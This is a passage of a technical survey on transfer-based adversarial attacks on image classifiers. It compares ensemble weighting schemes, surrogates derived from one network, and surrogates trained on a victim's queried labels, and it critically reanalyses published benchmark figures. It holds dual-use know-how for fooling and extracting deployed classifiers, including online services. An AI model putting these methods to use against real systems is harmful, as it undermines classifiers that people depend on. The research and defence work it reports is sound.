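The two approaches also work together. In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked four ResNets at once and tested the images on three transformers. The plain MI ensemble had an average success rate of 58.3%. Adding variance tuning raised this to 83.5%, while adding one random resizing per step (DI) instead raised it to 69.9%. The benchmark used a different set of transformers, so only the differences within each study are comparable.

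### Reweighting and correcting the members

Several later methods replace the plain average with something more elaborate. Wang and colleagues tested four of them on the same surrogates.

SVRE treats the disagreement between the networks' gradients as noise. Optimisation algorithms that process one training example at a time can use a correction to reduce variance, and SVRE applies the same correction across networks. AdaEA adjusts the weight of each surrogate during the attack and damps the parts of the gradient where the networks disagree. SMER perturbs the image on one surrogate after another, in random order, and uses reinforcement learning to set each surrogate's weight. CWA (common weakness attack) searches for an image that lies on a flat part of the loss surface and close to a local optimum of every surrogate.

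| Attack on four surrogates | Published average | Nine held-out models | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 66.8 | 52.2 | 54.4 |
| SVRE | 66.2 | 51.4 | 54.2 |
| AdaEA | 67.1 | 52.6 | 54.1 |
| SMER | 65.3 | 51.7 | 55.3 |
| CWA | 59.7 | 43.2 | 39.7 |

Wang and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that equal weighting is suboptimal and that these four methods outperform it. SVRE, AdaEA and SMER are within one point of the plain ensemble in both held-out columns. With 1,000 images, the standard error of a success rate near 50% is about 1.6 points, so differences of this size may be due to chance. CWA is clearly worse than the plain ensemble, by 9 points on the held-out models and nearly 15 on the transformers.

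CWA's poor result is surprising because Chen and colleagues, who invented it, reported some of the largest gains for any ensemble method. They approximate a network's loss near its closest local optimum. In this approximation, the attack loses strength on a network in proportion to the curvature there and to the squared distance between the image and the optimum. They assume that curvature and distance are uncorrelated, so making the average of each small limits the loss of strength across networks.

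Each step of the attack has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the plain logit ensemble and move a little way *against* the attack, to a point where the surrogates do better.
2. From there, visit the surrogates one at a time. At each, compute the gradient, divide it by its length and take a small step along it, with momentum.
3. Treat the whole displacement from these small steps as a single gradient, add it to a running sum and move the original image by the sign of that sum.

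Part 1 favours flat regions, much as the neighbourhood attacks do, and Part 2 favours directions on which the networks agree. Dividing by length stops a network with large gradients from outweighing the rest. Each step needs two gradients per surrogate, twice as many as the plain ensemble. Chen and colleagues found that CWA kept its lead in their main test when they halved its number of steps.

Their main test used six surrogates: four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained networks. They repeated it with the ResNets alone and with the four surrogates from the 2017 momentum study. The table averages their results over three transformers and over eight adversarially trained victims. The figures for CWA with six surrogates come from a run without momentum.

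| Surrogates | Transformers, plain | Transformers, CWA | Adv. trained, plain | Adv. trained, CWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ResNets | 58.3 | 53.1 | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Three Inception networks and a ResNet | 56.6 | 57.9 | 34.9 | 37.3 |
| Four ResNets and two adversarially trained networks | 63.8 | 74.7 | 37.2 | 76.5 |

CWA's large gains depend on the two adversarially trained surrogates. Without them, it scores 5 points lower than the plain ensemble on transformers in one test and about 1 point higher in the other. The benchmark used four ordinary networks, so a poor result for CWA there is consistent with the original data.

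Adding the two extra surrogates barely improved the plain ensemble's score on the adversarially trained victims, from 34.8% to 37.2%. Much of that score probably comes from errors the victims make on the original images. FGSM with a budget of 4/255 scored 38.8% against one of these victims, and quadrupling the budget added 7 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the small gain to the four ordinary networks overwhelming the information from the other two. Equal weights on the logits would have this effect if the ordinary networks have much larger gradients. Dividing each gradient by its length removes the imbalance.

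Testing the two parts of CWA separately supports this explanation. With the six surrogates, part 2 alone averaged 73.6% on the adversarially trained victims, while the search for flat regions averaged 36.5%, no better than the plain ensemble. With the four ResNets as surrogates and transformers as victims, the search for flat regions did best, reaching 67.7%, compared with 58.3% for the plain ensemble and 55.0% for part 2.

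The benchmark's 15-point deficit is still larger than anything in the original tests. The step size may be one reason. Chen and colleagues used an outer step of 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that CWA's success falls sharply below 0.01. The benchmark's general setting is 1.6/255, or about 0.0063, but Wang and colleagues may have made an exception for CWA, since they keep the detailed settings of each attack in their code.

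SVRE did better in the tests by Chen and colleagues than in the benchmark. It beat the plain ensemble on transformers by 8 points with four ResNets and by 5 with the surrogates from 2017. DI did even better in both cases, and it needs no more gradients than the plain ensemble. With a budget of 4/255 and all six surrogates, SVRE reached 21.5% on the transformers, 3 points below the plain ensemble's 24.5%, while CWA reached 23.9% and DI 34.0%. For an attacker with ordinary surrogates, DI is simpler and works better than SVRE or CWA.

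Chen and colleagues also combined CWA with SSA, which averages gradients over copies of the image with random changes to their frequencies. With four ResNets, they judged the combination better than the other attacks. On the three transformers, however, the combination averaged 77.1%, compared with 84.1% for SSA alone.

Some of their highest figures are for victims that were not fully held out. Four of the defences in their tests add noise to the image, compress it or process it in some other way, then pass it to a ResNet-50, and the main surrogates also include a ResNet-50. The plain ensemble of four ResNets beat these defences 97.4% of the time. With the surrogates from 2017, which include no ResNet-50, the rate was 80.6%. Including a defended copy of a surrogate among the victims can inflate the average, just as including the surrogate itself can.

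### Number or diversity?

A short calculation shows why the number of surrogates cannot be the whole answer. Suppose that all the surrogates' gradients have the same length, that each has a cosine similarity of *c* with the victim's gradient, and that any two surrogates have a similarity of *r* with each other. The similarity between the average of K gradients and the victim's gradient is then

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,r}}$$

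If the surrogates have nothing in common (r = 0), the similarity grows with the square root of K. Otherwise it approaches a ceiling of c/√r. The table shows how many times better the average is than a single gradient.

| Similarity between surrogates (r) | 2 networks | 4 networks | 16 networks | No limit on networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.40 | 1.94 | 3.51 | 7.07 |
| 0.2 | 1.29 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
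| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.26 | 1.37 | 1.41 |

Two very different networks are almost as good as any number of networks with a similarity of 0.5 to each other. Adding a network helps only if it differs from those already in the ensemble.

Real gradients seem to differ greatly between networks. Chen and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.024 between their surrogates and the victims on images from the plain ensemble. That is small, but about nine times the typical value for two random directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values. CWA raised it to 0.032. They report 0.185 for pairs of surrogates, which would set a low limit on what more members could add. However, this average may include each network paired with itself. In a group of six, those pairs alone would contribute 0.167, and the similarity between *different* surrogates would be only about 0.02. On that reading, an ensemble of four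 or six networks is still far from the limit.

The calculation assumes that every surrogate is equally similar to the victim, which is rarely true. Chen and colleagues ran CWA on four VGG networks and on four DenseNets. The VGG images fooled ResNet-152 81.5% of the time and the DenseNet images 99.5%. The sets were the same size, so the difference must come from the choice of family. That choice also matters for the plain ensemble. Images made on four ResNets fooled ResNet-152 96.1% of the time and Inception-v3 81.6%. Images made on the surrogates from 2017, three of them from the Inception family, fooled ResNet-152 80.3% of the time and Inception-v3 92.3%.

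On the three transformers, which belong to neither family, the two sets performed almost equally well (58.3% and 56.6%), so including two families instead of one did not help there. Variety among the surrogates seems to help mainly by making it more likely that one of them resembles the victim.

Even then, the combination rule has to give that member enough weight. One of the two adversarially trained surrogates in the main test by Chen and colleagues is XCiT, a type of transformer. Adding the pair to the four ResNets raised the plain ensemble's success on ViT-B/16, also a transformer, from 52.9% to 59.2%. With part 2 of CWA, which divides each network's gradient by its length, success rose from 48.8% to 84.5%, although the 84.5% run had no outer momentum.

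None of these comparisons varies the number of surrogates while keeping their kind fixed. In the closest two, going from one network to three added 26 points for MI-FGSM in 2017, and going from one to four added 24.5 points on held-out models in 2026. Both also introduced new designs, so they measure the combined effect of number and diversity. Separating the two would require comparing an ensemble that adds models from one family with another that adds a new family each time, using the same total number of gradients and the same held-out victims.

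## Making many surrogates from one network

An ensemble attack needs several trained networks. Anyone can download dozens for ImageNet, but a specialised task may have one public network or none, and training more takes a lot of computation. Several methods therefore derive many slightly different networks from a single one. Some change it at random, and others save its weights at different points in training. None of these methods queries the victim. The variants all share one architecture, so they may not differ enough for their individual peculiarities to cancel out.

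### Ghost Networks: random damage during the attack

The cheapest method needs no training at all. Li, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, disturb a trained network afresh at every step of the attack and call each disturbed version a ghost. In Inception networks they add dropout throughout, which sets a small random share of the intermediate values to zero. ResNets have skip connections, which carry a block's input past the block's own layers, and there the method rescales each connection at random:

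$$x_{l+1} = \lambda_l\, x_l + F(x_l), \qquad \lambda_l \sim U[1-\Lambda,\, 1+\Lambda]$$

Here x_l is the input to block l, F is the block's computation, and an unmodified network has λ = 1 everywhere. The disturbances multiply with depth, so Λ is 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.12 for the deeper ResNet-152. These values lower the network's accuracy by about 10%.

The attacker stores one network and computes one gradient per step, as in the plain attack. Li, Bai and colleagues tested this method on 5,000 images, using ten steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows the average success rate of attacks made with ResNet-50 against eight other networks, three of them adversarially trained.

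| Attacked at each step | Gradients per step | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intact ResNet-50 | 1 | 16.3 | 29.4 |
| The same ghost every time | 1 | 8.4 | 17.4 |
| A new ghost | 1 | 23.4 | 39.4 |
| The same ten ghosts every time | 10 | 28.8 | 44.5 |
| Ten new ghosts | 10 | 35.9 | 50.6 |

A single ghost is a much worse surrogate than the intact network, so the gain comes entirely from switching between ghosts. The gain is smaller for other surrogates. With Inception-v3, using a new ghost at each step raised MI-FGSM's success rate only from 13.7% to 17.6%.

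Li, Bai and colleagues also compared ghosts with three ResNet-50s trained from different random starts. At three gradients per step, MI-FGSM's success rate averaged 46.8% with the three trained networks as surrogates and 52.5% with ghosts of one of them. Both averages include the surrogate ResNet-50 as a target. Ghosts of all three reached 54.3%, so the two extra training runs added under two points. Ghosts also helped an ensemble of different architectures, raising MI-FGSM's average from 73.1% to 82.2% with five networks as surrogates and the sixth held out.

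Another team's re-implementation, in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), suggests that the gain persists when the attack already includes stronger refinements. In targeted attacks from ResNet-50 that already used momentum, shifting and random resizing, adding ghost networks raised success on VGG-16 from 62.8% to 80.7%.

### LGV: training on at a high learning rate

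*LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022), short for "large geometric vicinity", varies the network's weights. The attacker takes a trained ResNet-50 and trains it for ten more epochs (passes through the training data) at a constant learning rate of 0.05, half the initial rate of the original training. The large updates keep the weights from settling, so they move through a wide region of good weights. The attacker saves the weights four times per epoch, for a total of 40 sets. Each step of the attack then uses one set, in random order.

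The original network took 130 epochs, so LGV adds about 8% to the training computation. Forty copies of a ResNet-50 take up roughly 4 gigabytes. The attack itself needs no more computation than I-FGSM.

In the main test, every attack ran for 50 steps and computed one gradient per step, with a small perturbation budget of 4/255. All eight victims had classified the 2,000 original images correctly. Four victims were ResNets or close variants, and the other four were DenseNet-201, VGG-19 and two Inception networks.

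| Attack from ResNet-50 | ResNet-type victims | Other convolutional victims |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 33.8 | 12.5 |
| Momentum | 40.5 | 16.1 |
| Ghost Networks | 49.6 | 17.6 |
| DI and momentum | 70.4 | 37.1 |
| LGV | 86.7 | 55.1 |
| LGV, DI and momentum | 91.1 | 72.1 |

LGV succeeds more than four times as often as the plain attack on the less similar victims, and in this comparison both attacks used the same number of gradients. A control that added random noise to the weights scored 46.4% and 16.5%, and Ghost Networks did little better. Adding ghosts to LGV slightly lowered its success. Gubri and colleagues infer that ghosts are a poor substitute for sampling nearby weights directly.

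The researchers explain LGV's success partly by flatness. When they averaged the 40 sets into a single network, the sharpest curvature of its training loss was 30, compared with 558 for the original. Attacking this one network already gave 68.0% and 32.6%. The remaining gain comes from the variety among the sets. Variations collected from one trained network also helped when added to another, by 8.6 points more than random variations did, so the variety is not just noise.

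### Sampling from a Bayesian posterior

An attacker who knows the victim's architecture and training data still does not know its weights, because training starts from random values and uses the images in random order. Bayesian statistics describes this uncertainty with a *posterior*, a probability distribution over weights given the data. The attacker can draw many networks from the posterior and look for a change to the image that fools them on average.

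Exact sampling is impossible for a large network. An earlier study, *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2020), approximated it with a training method called cSGLD, which divides one training run into cycles. Each cycle starts with a high learning rate to reach a new region of weights, then lowers the rate, adds noise and saves several samples. At each step, the attack uses one sample for each architecture.

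This study, unlike most others, includes a comparison with a *deep ensemble* of independently trained networks and reports how much computation the training took. On ImageNet, using I-FGSM with a cap on the change to each pixel and a victim of the same architecture, it took 4.3 independently trained networks to match cSGLD. Training them took 5.92 exaflops (one exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations), 2.5 times the 2.36 exaflops needed for cSGLD.

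Gubri and colleagues also compared the two using equal training compute on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and handwritten digits. When the attacker knew the victim's architecture, cSGLD gained between 1.6 and 82.0 points. When the victim's architecture was not among the surrogates, the difference ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 83.2. For the same compute, posterior sampling is therefore reliably better when the attacker knows the victim's architecture, and usually but not always better when they have to guess it.

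MBA ("More Bayesian Attack") applies the same idea to a network that already exists. According to Wang and colleagues, it obtains an approximate posterior from a single fine-tuning run. The attacker draws several networks from this posterior and raises their average loss, which takes several gradients per step, while LGV takes one.

### Checkpoints from a single training run

In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training* (CVPR 2025), Li, He and colleagues proposed using versions of a network saved partway through its training as surrogates. They argue that a network first learns patterns that any network would need for the task and later the peculiarities of its training images, so the best surrogates should come from the middle of training.

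They trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, saved checkpoints along the way and measured each one's accuracy gap, which is its accuracy on the training images minus its accuracy on separate validation images. A large gap indicates overfitting. The selection has three steps:

1. Discard any checkpoint whose validation accuracy is below 60% of the final value.
2. Give checkpoint t a weight proportional to exp(−gap).
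3. Keep the highest-weighted checkpoints until they hold 98% of the total weight.

The gap has to be in percentage points, because fractions would make the weights almost equal. A checkpoint with a gap of 2 points then gets about 20 times the weight of one with a gap of 5. On ImageNet about 40 checkpoints remain, and the attack averages the gradients of all of them at every step, so ten steps require about 400 gradients per image. Public networks rarely come with their checkpoints, so the attacker also has to carry out a complete training run.

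The ImageNet experiments used I-FGSM with a budget of 16/255. The convolutional victims were three ResNet-type networks and Inception-v4. The ordinary ensemble consisted of ResNet-18, Inception-v3 and two small vision transformers.

| Surrogates | Gradients per step | Convolutional victims | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different networks | 4 | 52.4 | 37.6 |
| LGV on ResNet-18 | 40 | 85.2 | 29.1 |
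| ResNet-18 checkpoints | about 40 | 89.1 | 33.3 |
| ResNet-18 checkpoints, four drawn at random | 4 | 82.1 | 26.8 |
| ResNet-18 and small-transformer checkpoints | all selected | 91.1 | 61.8 |

When both attacks use four gradients per step, the checkpoints beat the ensemble by 30 points on convolutional victims but trail it by 11 on transformers. The lead on convolutional victims partly reflects the choice of networks, because half the ensemble is transformers and most of the convolutional victims are related to ResNet-18. However, the checkpoints also lead by 26 points on Inception-v4, which resembles a member of the ensemble. The tables don't include an attack that uses only the finished ResNet-18, so they don't show how much the checkpoints add to it.

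The selection rule matters, since the selected checkpoints averaged 61.2% success over all eight victims, compared with 54.3% for checkpoints drawn uniformly from the whole run. Adding momentum then raised success on the transformers from 33.3% to 53.2%, so the older refinements are still useful alongside checkpoints.

On CIFAR-10, attacks using checkpoints of one ResNet-18 fooled four convolutional victims on 99.9% of images, compared with 91.7% for an ensemble of four architectures. Li, He and colleagues then trained ten networks of each architecture and attacked all 40 at once, which raised the ensemble's rate to 98.2%. With equal numbers of models, the checkpoints' lead fell from 8.2 points to 1.7. The larger ensemble needed 40 training runs instead of one. Rates this close to 100% make it hard to tell which attack is stronger.

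The method also worked with little data. With 5,000 images, 10% of CIFAR-10's training set, average success was 98.4%. It was the same when the victims trained only on the other 45,000 images, so overlapping data cannot explain the result. A surrogate trained on similar pictures from ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10 reached 98.2%. These tests were easy, with small images, ten classes, convolutional victims and a budget of 16/255. On ImageNet, halving the training set to 600,000 images lowered average success over the eight victims from 61.2% to 58.9%.

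### DRA: one surrogate with better gradients

DRA ("distribution-relevant attack") keeps a single network and improves its gradients. Ordinary training rewards correct answers but doesn't directly constrain how the network's output changes with the pixels, so two accurate networks can have very different gradients. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate with an extra penalty on the distance between two gradients with respect to the pixels. One is the gradient of the log-probability the network assigns to class y. The other is the gradient of log p(x | y), the log-density of real images x in that class.

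Stepping against the second gradient moves a picture of a dog towards images that are rare among pictures of dogs. Any classifier trained on ordinary pictures of dogs is likely to do badly on these images, whatever its architecture. The attacker stores one network and computes one gradient per attack step. Each fine-tuning step takes more computation than an ordinary training step because it requires differentiating a gradient.

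### The benchmark on held-out victims

In the 2026 benchmark, LGV and Ghost Networks appear to do worse than the plain ensemble of four networks, and MBA appears to do better. Wang and colleagues state that all the ensemble attacks used the same four surrogates but, judging by the results, LGV and Ghost Networks probably used only ResNet-50. Ghost Networks fooled Inception-v3 only 51.6% of the time and LGV 80.6%, while the plain ensemble, which included Inception-v3 as a surrogate, fooled it 99.5% of the time. MBA's 96.5% is consistent with one surrogate or four, but the method is designed for one network.

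The published averages therefore count the plain ensemble's successes on three of its own surrogates, which were probably held-out victims for the other attacks. Excluding all four networks makes the comparison fair.

| Attack | Extra training | Published average | Nine held-out models | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 | none | 38.3 | 27.7 | 22.8 |
| Ghost Networks | none | 43.9 | 30.1 | 24.7 |
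| LGV | a few epochs | 58.8 | 44.4 | 44.6 |
| Four networks | none | 66.8 | 52.2 | 54.4 |
| MBA | one fine-tuning run | 74.1 | 63.0 | 71.0 |
| DRA | one fine-tuning run | 86.4 | 82.2 | 82.0 |

The ranking stays the same, but MBA's lead over the plain ensemble grows from 7 points to 11 on the nine models and to nearly 17 on the transformers. Ghost Networks' low average is partly due to an odd score of 9.9% on the transformer Swin, where MI-FGSM alone gets 28.1%. On the other three transformers, Ghost Networks score 29.7% and MI-FGSM 21.1%. LGV may also be at a disadvantage, since ten steps with one set of weights per step would use only ten of its 40 sets.

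DRA's 82.0% on the transformers is impressive for one gradient per step. But MEF nearly matches it using an unmodified ResNet-50, though it computes 20 gradients per step. DI, which computes one gradient per step, is only four points below LGV.

TA-Bench's results are less favourable to DRA. Li and colleagues attacked from ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, using either I-FGSM or their strongest combination of simple refinements. The table shows victim accuracy, where lower values mean a stronger attack.

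| Surrogate | I-FGSM | Strongest combination |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified ResNet-50 | 87.8 | 35.7 |
| LGV | 74.8 | 31.8 |
| MBA | 63.4 | 27.1 |
| DRA | 48.6 | 51.1 |

With I-FGSM, DRA gains 39 points over the plain attack, far more than LGV or MBA, but with the strongest combination it is 15 points worse than the unmodified network. LGV and MBA still help there, though their gains shrink to 4 and 9 points. DRA's smoother gradients may already provide the benefit of the random image changes, and the fine-tuning may weaken it in some other way, but neither benchmark tests this. DRA's 86.4% in the 2026 benchmark was measured with momentum at a large budget, and adding further refinements may not improve on it.

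### When to retrain and when to collect

Retraining is most worthwhile when there are no public networks for the task, because the attacker has to train a surrogate anyway and saving checkpoints or posterior samples from that run requires almost nothing extra. The deep-ensemble comparison supports this choice, most clearly when the attacker knows the victim's architecture.

For a task like ImageNet, collecting public networks is the better start. It requires no training data, and four downloaded networks beat both Ghost Networks and LGV on the held-out transformers. MBA beats the four networks, but the attack using those four added only momentum. Chen and colleagues gained 12 points from random resizing, and a similar gain here would close most of the gap.

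The number of images also matters, because an attacker retrains only once but computes extra gradients for every image. Ten epochs on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images take about 12 million gradient computations, enough to run MEF on 60,000 images. For a thousand images, it is better to use the computation on the attack. For many more, MBA is the safest choice, since it improved on the unmodified surrogate with both the weak and the strong attack in TA-Bench.

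An attacker who can train two networks should choose them from different families. Adding checkpoints of a small transformer to those of ResNet-18 raised the success rate against transformers from 33.3% to 61.8% without lowering it against convolutional networks.

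## Training a surrogate on the victim's predicted labels

So far, the attacker has trained every surrogate on correct labels and never queried the victim. If the attacker can query the victim, they can instead train a surrogate on its predicted labels and then use the same attack.

In the three-pixel example, victim C has weights (1, 3, 1) and a bias of −2.2, and the perturbation from the ready-made surrogate made it more confident in the right answer. The attacker can do better by using C's answers to build a surrogate. If the attacker submits an all-black image and three images that each have a different pixel fully lit, C returns "cat" probabilities of 0.10, 0.23, 0.69 and 0.23. Converted back to scores, these are −2.2, −1.2, 0.8 and −1.2. The first is the bias, and the increases over it (1, 3 and 1) are the weights. The attacker now has an exact copy of C and can use a budget of 0.1 to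 lower the original image's score from 0.3 to −0.2.

If C returned only its top class, the same queries would produce "dog", "dog", "cat", "dog". The attacker would learn little more than which side of the boundary each of the four points lies on. A real network is nonlinear and has far more inputs, so the attacker has to choose the queries well and can only approximate the network.

### Papernot's method

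Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, gave the attacker very little: the victim's top class for any submitted image, and no training data, architecture or probabilities. They call the victim an oracle. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect a small set of seed images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task.
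3. Ask the victim for the label of every image that does not have one yet.
4. Train the surrogate on these labels.
5. Make one new image from each existing image, using the surrogate's gradients, and add the new images to the set.
6. Go back to step 3.

Step 5 uses the surrogate's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class's output with respect to every pixel. From it the attacker takes the row for the class that the victim named, and moves each pixel by a fixed amount λ in the direction of the sign:

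$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(J_F(x)[\tilde O(x)]\big)$$

Here F is the surrogate and Õ(x) is the victim's label for x. The training set doubles each round, so n seeds grow to n × 2^ρ images after ρ rounds, and each image requires one query. Papernot and colleagues first tried random noise as queries, but surrogates trained on the resulting labels learned nothing useful.

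Because of the plus sign in the formula, each step raises the surrogate's output for the victim's label and so moves the image further into its class, the opposite of an attack. If the victim gives the new image the same label, that label only confirms what the surrogate had already learned. One refinement reverses the sign every few rounds. After nine rounds, the surrogate of a digit-reading network agreed with its victim on 89.3% of test images with the reversal and on 78.0% without it. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the reversal helps because the original steps eventually push pixels out of their valid range. Another possible reason is that reversed steps move images towards the class boundary, where the victim's answers are more informative.

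A second refinement limits the doubling. After the first σ rounds, the attacker picks κ images at random in each round and makes new images only from those. The total number of queries is then n × 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). With n = 100 seeds, ρ = 10 rounds, σ = 3 and κ = 400, the attacker makes 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.

### Digits, traffic signs and three online services

The first victim was a digit classifier that MetaMind, an online machine-learning service, had trained on 50,000 images from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The classifier was right on 94.97% of validation images. Papernot and colleagues trained one surrogate from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the first surrogate was right on only 81.2% of test digits and the second on only 67.0%, but their FGSM images fooled MetaMind's classifier 84.2% and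 78.7% of the time, respectively.

They then attacked digit classifiers built with Amazon's and Google's services, starting each attack from 100 seeds. The surrogate was either a neural network or a logistic regression, a linear classifier like the one in the toy example. The table shows what share of 10,000 FGSM images each service misclassified.

| Queries | Amazon, network | Amazon, logistic | Google, network | Google, logistic |
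|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.4 | 96.2 | 84.5 | 88.9 |
| 6,400 | 96.8 | 96.4 | 97.2 | 92.1 |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.7 | 95.8 | 91.6 | 97.7 |

Amazon's documentation showed that its classifier was a logistic regression, which explains why a logistic surrogate did so well after 800 queries. All three victims belonged to the researchers' own accounts, but the services had chosen and trained the models, which the researchers could not inspect. In 2016 these results were new evidence that an attacker did not need a large labelled dataset.

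The success rates are less informative about current attacks, because the budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77/255, nearly five times the 16/255 common on ImageNet. A digit stays readable under such a change because it is mostly pure black and white. A surrogate's images fooled a locally trained digit classifier 22% of the time at a budget of 0.25 and 85% at 0.5. The method also needed more queries on harder images. For 43 classes of traffic signs, Papernot and colleagues used 500 or 1,000 seeds and six rounds, which implies 32,000 or 64,000 queries. The resulting images fooled a local network 64% to 69% of the time.

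The paper concludes that the surrogate's architecture has a limited effect, but in its own comparison of nine architectures, transfer ranged from 43.5% to 75.7% at a budget of 0.4. The surrogate with the same architecture as the victim transferred best.

These experiments show that the victim's labels are sufficient for an attack. Testing whether they are better than correct labels would require a comparison with a surrogate trained on correct labels. None of the experiments includes one, because the attacker was assumed to have no correct labels.

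### How many labels change?

One reason to expect little from relabelling is that it changes few labels when the victim is accurate. If the victim is right on 95% of the attacker's images, only one label in twenty differs between the two training sets. Those images may have a disproportionate effect, since many probably lie near a class boundary, but two networks trained on such similar data should still have similar gradients.

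By this argument, the victim's answers could help a lot in three cases: the attacker has images without labels, the victim makes many errors of its own, or the victim returns probabilities, which carry information even when the top class is correct.

Papernot's attack falls under the first. Anyone could have labelled the 150 seed digits by hand, and MetaMind's classifier would have mislabelled about eight of them. The other 9,450 images in the final set were synthetic and had no labels until the victim supplied them.

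### The same data with and without the victim's labels

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) comes closest to the missing comparison. Its "pure" attack trains a surrogate on the victim's own training images with their original labels and makes no queries. Its "adaptive" attack queries the victim for labels to replace the originals, then runs Papernot's procedure. Both use a small convolutional network as the surrogate.

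One undefended victim is a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, which classifies 92.8% of test images correctly. The other is a VGG-16 trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and it classifies 93.6% correctly. The table gives the share of altered images that each victim got wrong in untargeted attacks, calculated from the published accuracies. The C&W and EAD attacks look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate.

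| Attack | CIFAR-10, pure | CIFAR-10, adaptive | Fashion-MNIST, pure | Fashion-MNIST, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 55.7 | 66.6 | 57.1 | 76.6 |
| I-FGSM | 54.7 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 87.7 |
| PGD | 54.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 88.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 61.6 | 74.1 | 64.9 | 88.9 |
| C&W | 7.7 | 1.4 | 8.6 | 3.9 |
| EAD | 8.1 | 1.3 | 9.5 | 6.1 |

The adaptive surrogate improves all four attacks that use the full budget, by 7 to 12 points on CIFAR-10 and by 20 to 26 on Fashion-MNIST. The targeted versions of these attacks gain 4 to 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 to 36 on Fashion-MNIST. These gains are not small, so they seem at first to contradict the argument about relabelling.

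The bottom two rows show a flaw in the comparison. Under C&W in the adaptive test, the CIFAR-10 network classified 98.6% of the images correctly, although its accuracy on unaltered images is only 92.8%. That is possible only if the adaptive test used images that the network had originally classified correctly. In the pure test, it classified 92.3% of C&W images correctly, close to its ordinary accuracy, so that test apparently included images it got wrong even without an attack. The published figures therefore make the pure attack look more effective than it is.

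C&W images lie just past the surrogate's decision boundary and hardly ever transfer, so the C&W row is a good estimate of how often each victim errs without an effective attack. I use that rate as *e* in the correction (s − e)/(1 − e), where *s* is the measured success rate. After correction, training the surrogate on predicted labels raises MI-FGSM's success rate from 58.4% to 73.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.6% to 88.4% on Fashion-MNIST. PGD, the plain attack, gains 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 29 on Fashion-MNIST after the same correction.

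### More images or better labels?

The adaptive attack changes the amount of training as well as the labels. It runs four rounds of training, and the published algorithm doubles the training set between rounds. On CIFAR-10, the last round therefore uses 400,000 images, while the pure surrogate uses 50,000. Both train for 100 epochs, so the last adaptive surrogate also gets eight times as many weight updates.

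The pure surrogate had no data augmentation either, although Mahmood and colleagues used it to train the CIFAR-10 victim. An ordinary attacker without query access would shift and flip the images, since this takes little effort. Part of the adaptive attack's lead may simply come from its larger training set.

Relabelling the original images can explain very little of the gain from training on the victim's predicted labels. The victim trained on these same images, and a network usually classifies more of its training images correctly than its test images, so the victim probably changed well under 7% of the CIFAR-10 labels. The gain must come mainly from the 350,000 synthetic images, which had no original labels.

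Even for those images, it is unclear how much the victim's labels contributed. Mahmood and colleagues use Papernot's original step, which moves an image further into its class, so the victim may often have given the new image the same label as the original. A control could have copied the original's label to the new image without a query. If a surrogate trained this way transferred equally well, the queries for the new images would have been unnecessary.

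### Victims that make their own errors

Mahmood and colleagues also attacked nine defended classifiers, training a new adaptive surrogate on the labels each one predicted. Some of these defences greatly lower accuracy on unmodified images, so attacking them tests whether training a surrogate on the victim's errors helps the attack.

The table covers MI-FGSM on CIFAR-10. The attack columns use the C&W correction described above, applied separately to each victim. BaRT and BUZz appear with their smallest and largest settings.

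| Victim | How the defence works | Ordinary accuracy | Pure | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | none | 92.8 | 58.4 | 73.7 |
| k-WTA | keeps only the strongest activations | 87.5 | 54.9 | 85.9 |
| ADP | trains three networks to differ | 94.3 | 58.7 | 85.2 |
| DistC | classifies many randomly resized copies | 83.2 | 51.2 | 74.1 |
| ECOC | several networks predict the bits of a code | 89.1 | 57.4 | 76.8 |
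| FD | compresses the image | 71.3 | 41.6 | 58.9 |
| BaRT-1 | applies one random transformation | 85.7 | 44.5 | 56.6 |
| BaRT-10 | applies ten random transformations | 48.7 | 21.7 | 34.3 |
| Odds | adds noise and tests the logits | 71.4 | 33.9 | 40.7 |
| ComDefend | compresses and rebuilds the image | 88.5 | 58.1 | 64.5 |
| BUZz-2 | two classifiers must agree | 85.1 | 27.9 | 24.8 |
| BUZz-8 | eight classifiers must agree | 75.7 | 10.6 | 7.4 |

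A victim's error rate does not predict the gain. FD misclassifies four times as many ordinary images as the undefended network, but the adaptive surrogate gains 17 points against FD and 15 against the undefended network. The largest gains are against k-WTA (31 points) and ADP (26), both of which are at least nearly as accurate as the undefended network. The gain against BaRT-10, which misclassifies half the images, is 13 points. BaRT-10's random transformations change its errors from one query to the next, so many of its labels are noise that a surrogate cannot usefully copy.

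The k-WTA result illustrates a general benefit of surrogates. The defence makes the victim's own gradients useless, but an attacker with a surrogate computes gradients on that network instead. This benefit doesn't explain the additional 31 points, because the pure surrogate has it too.

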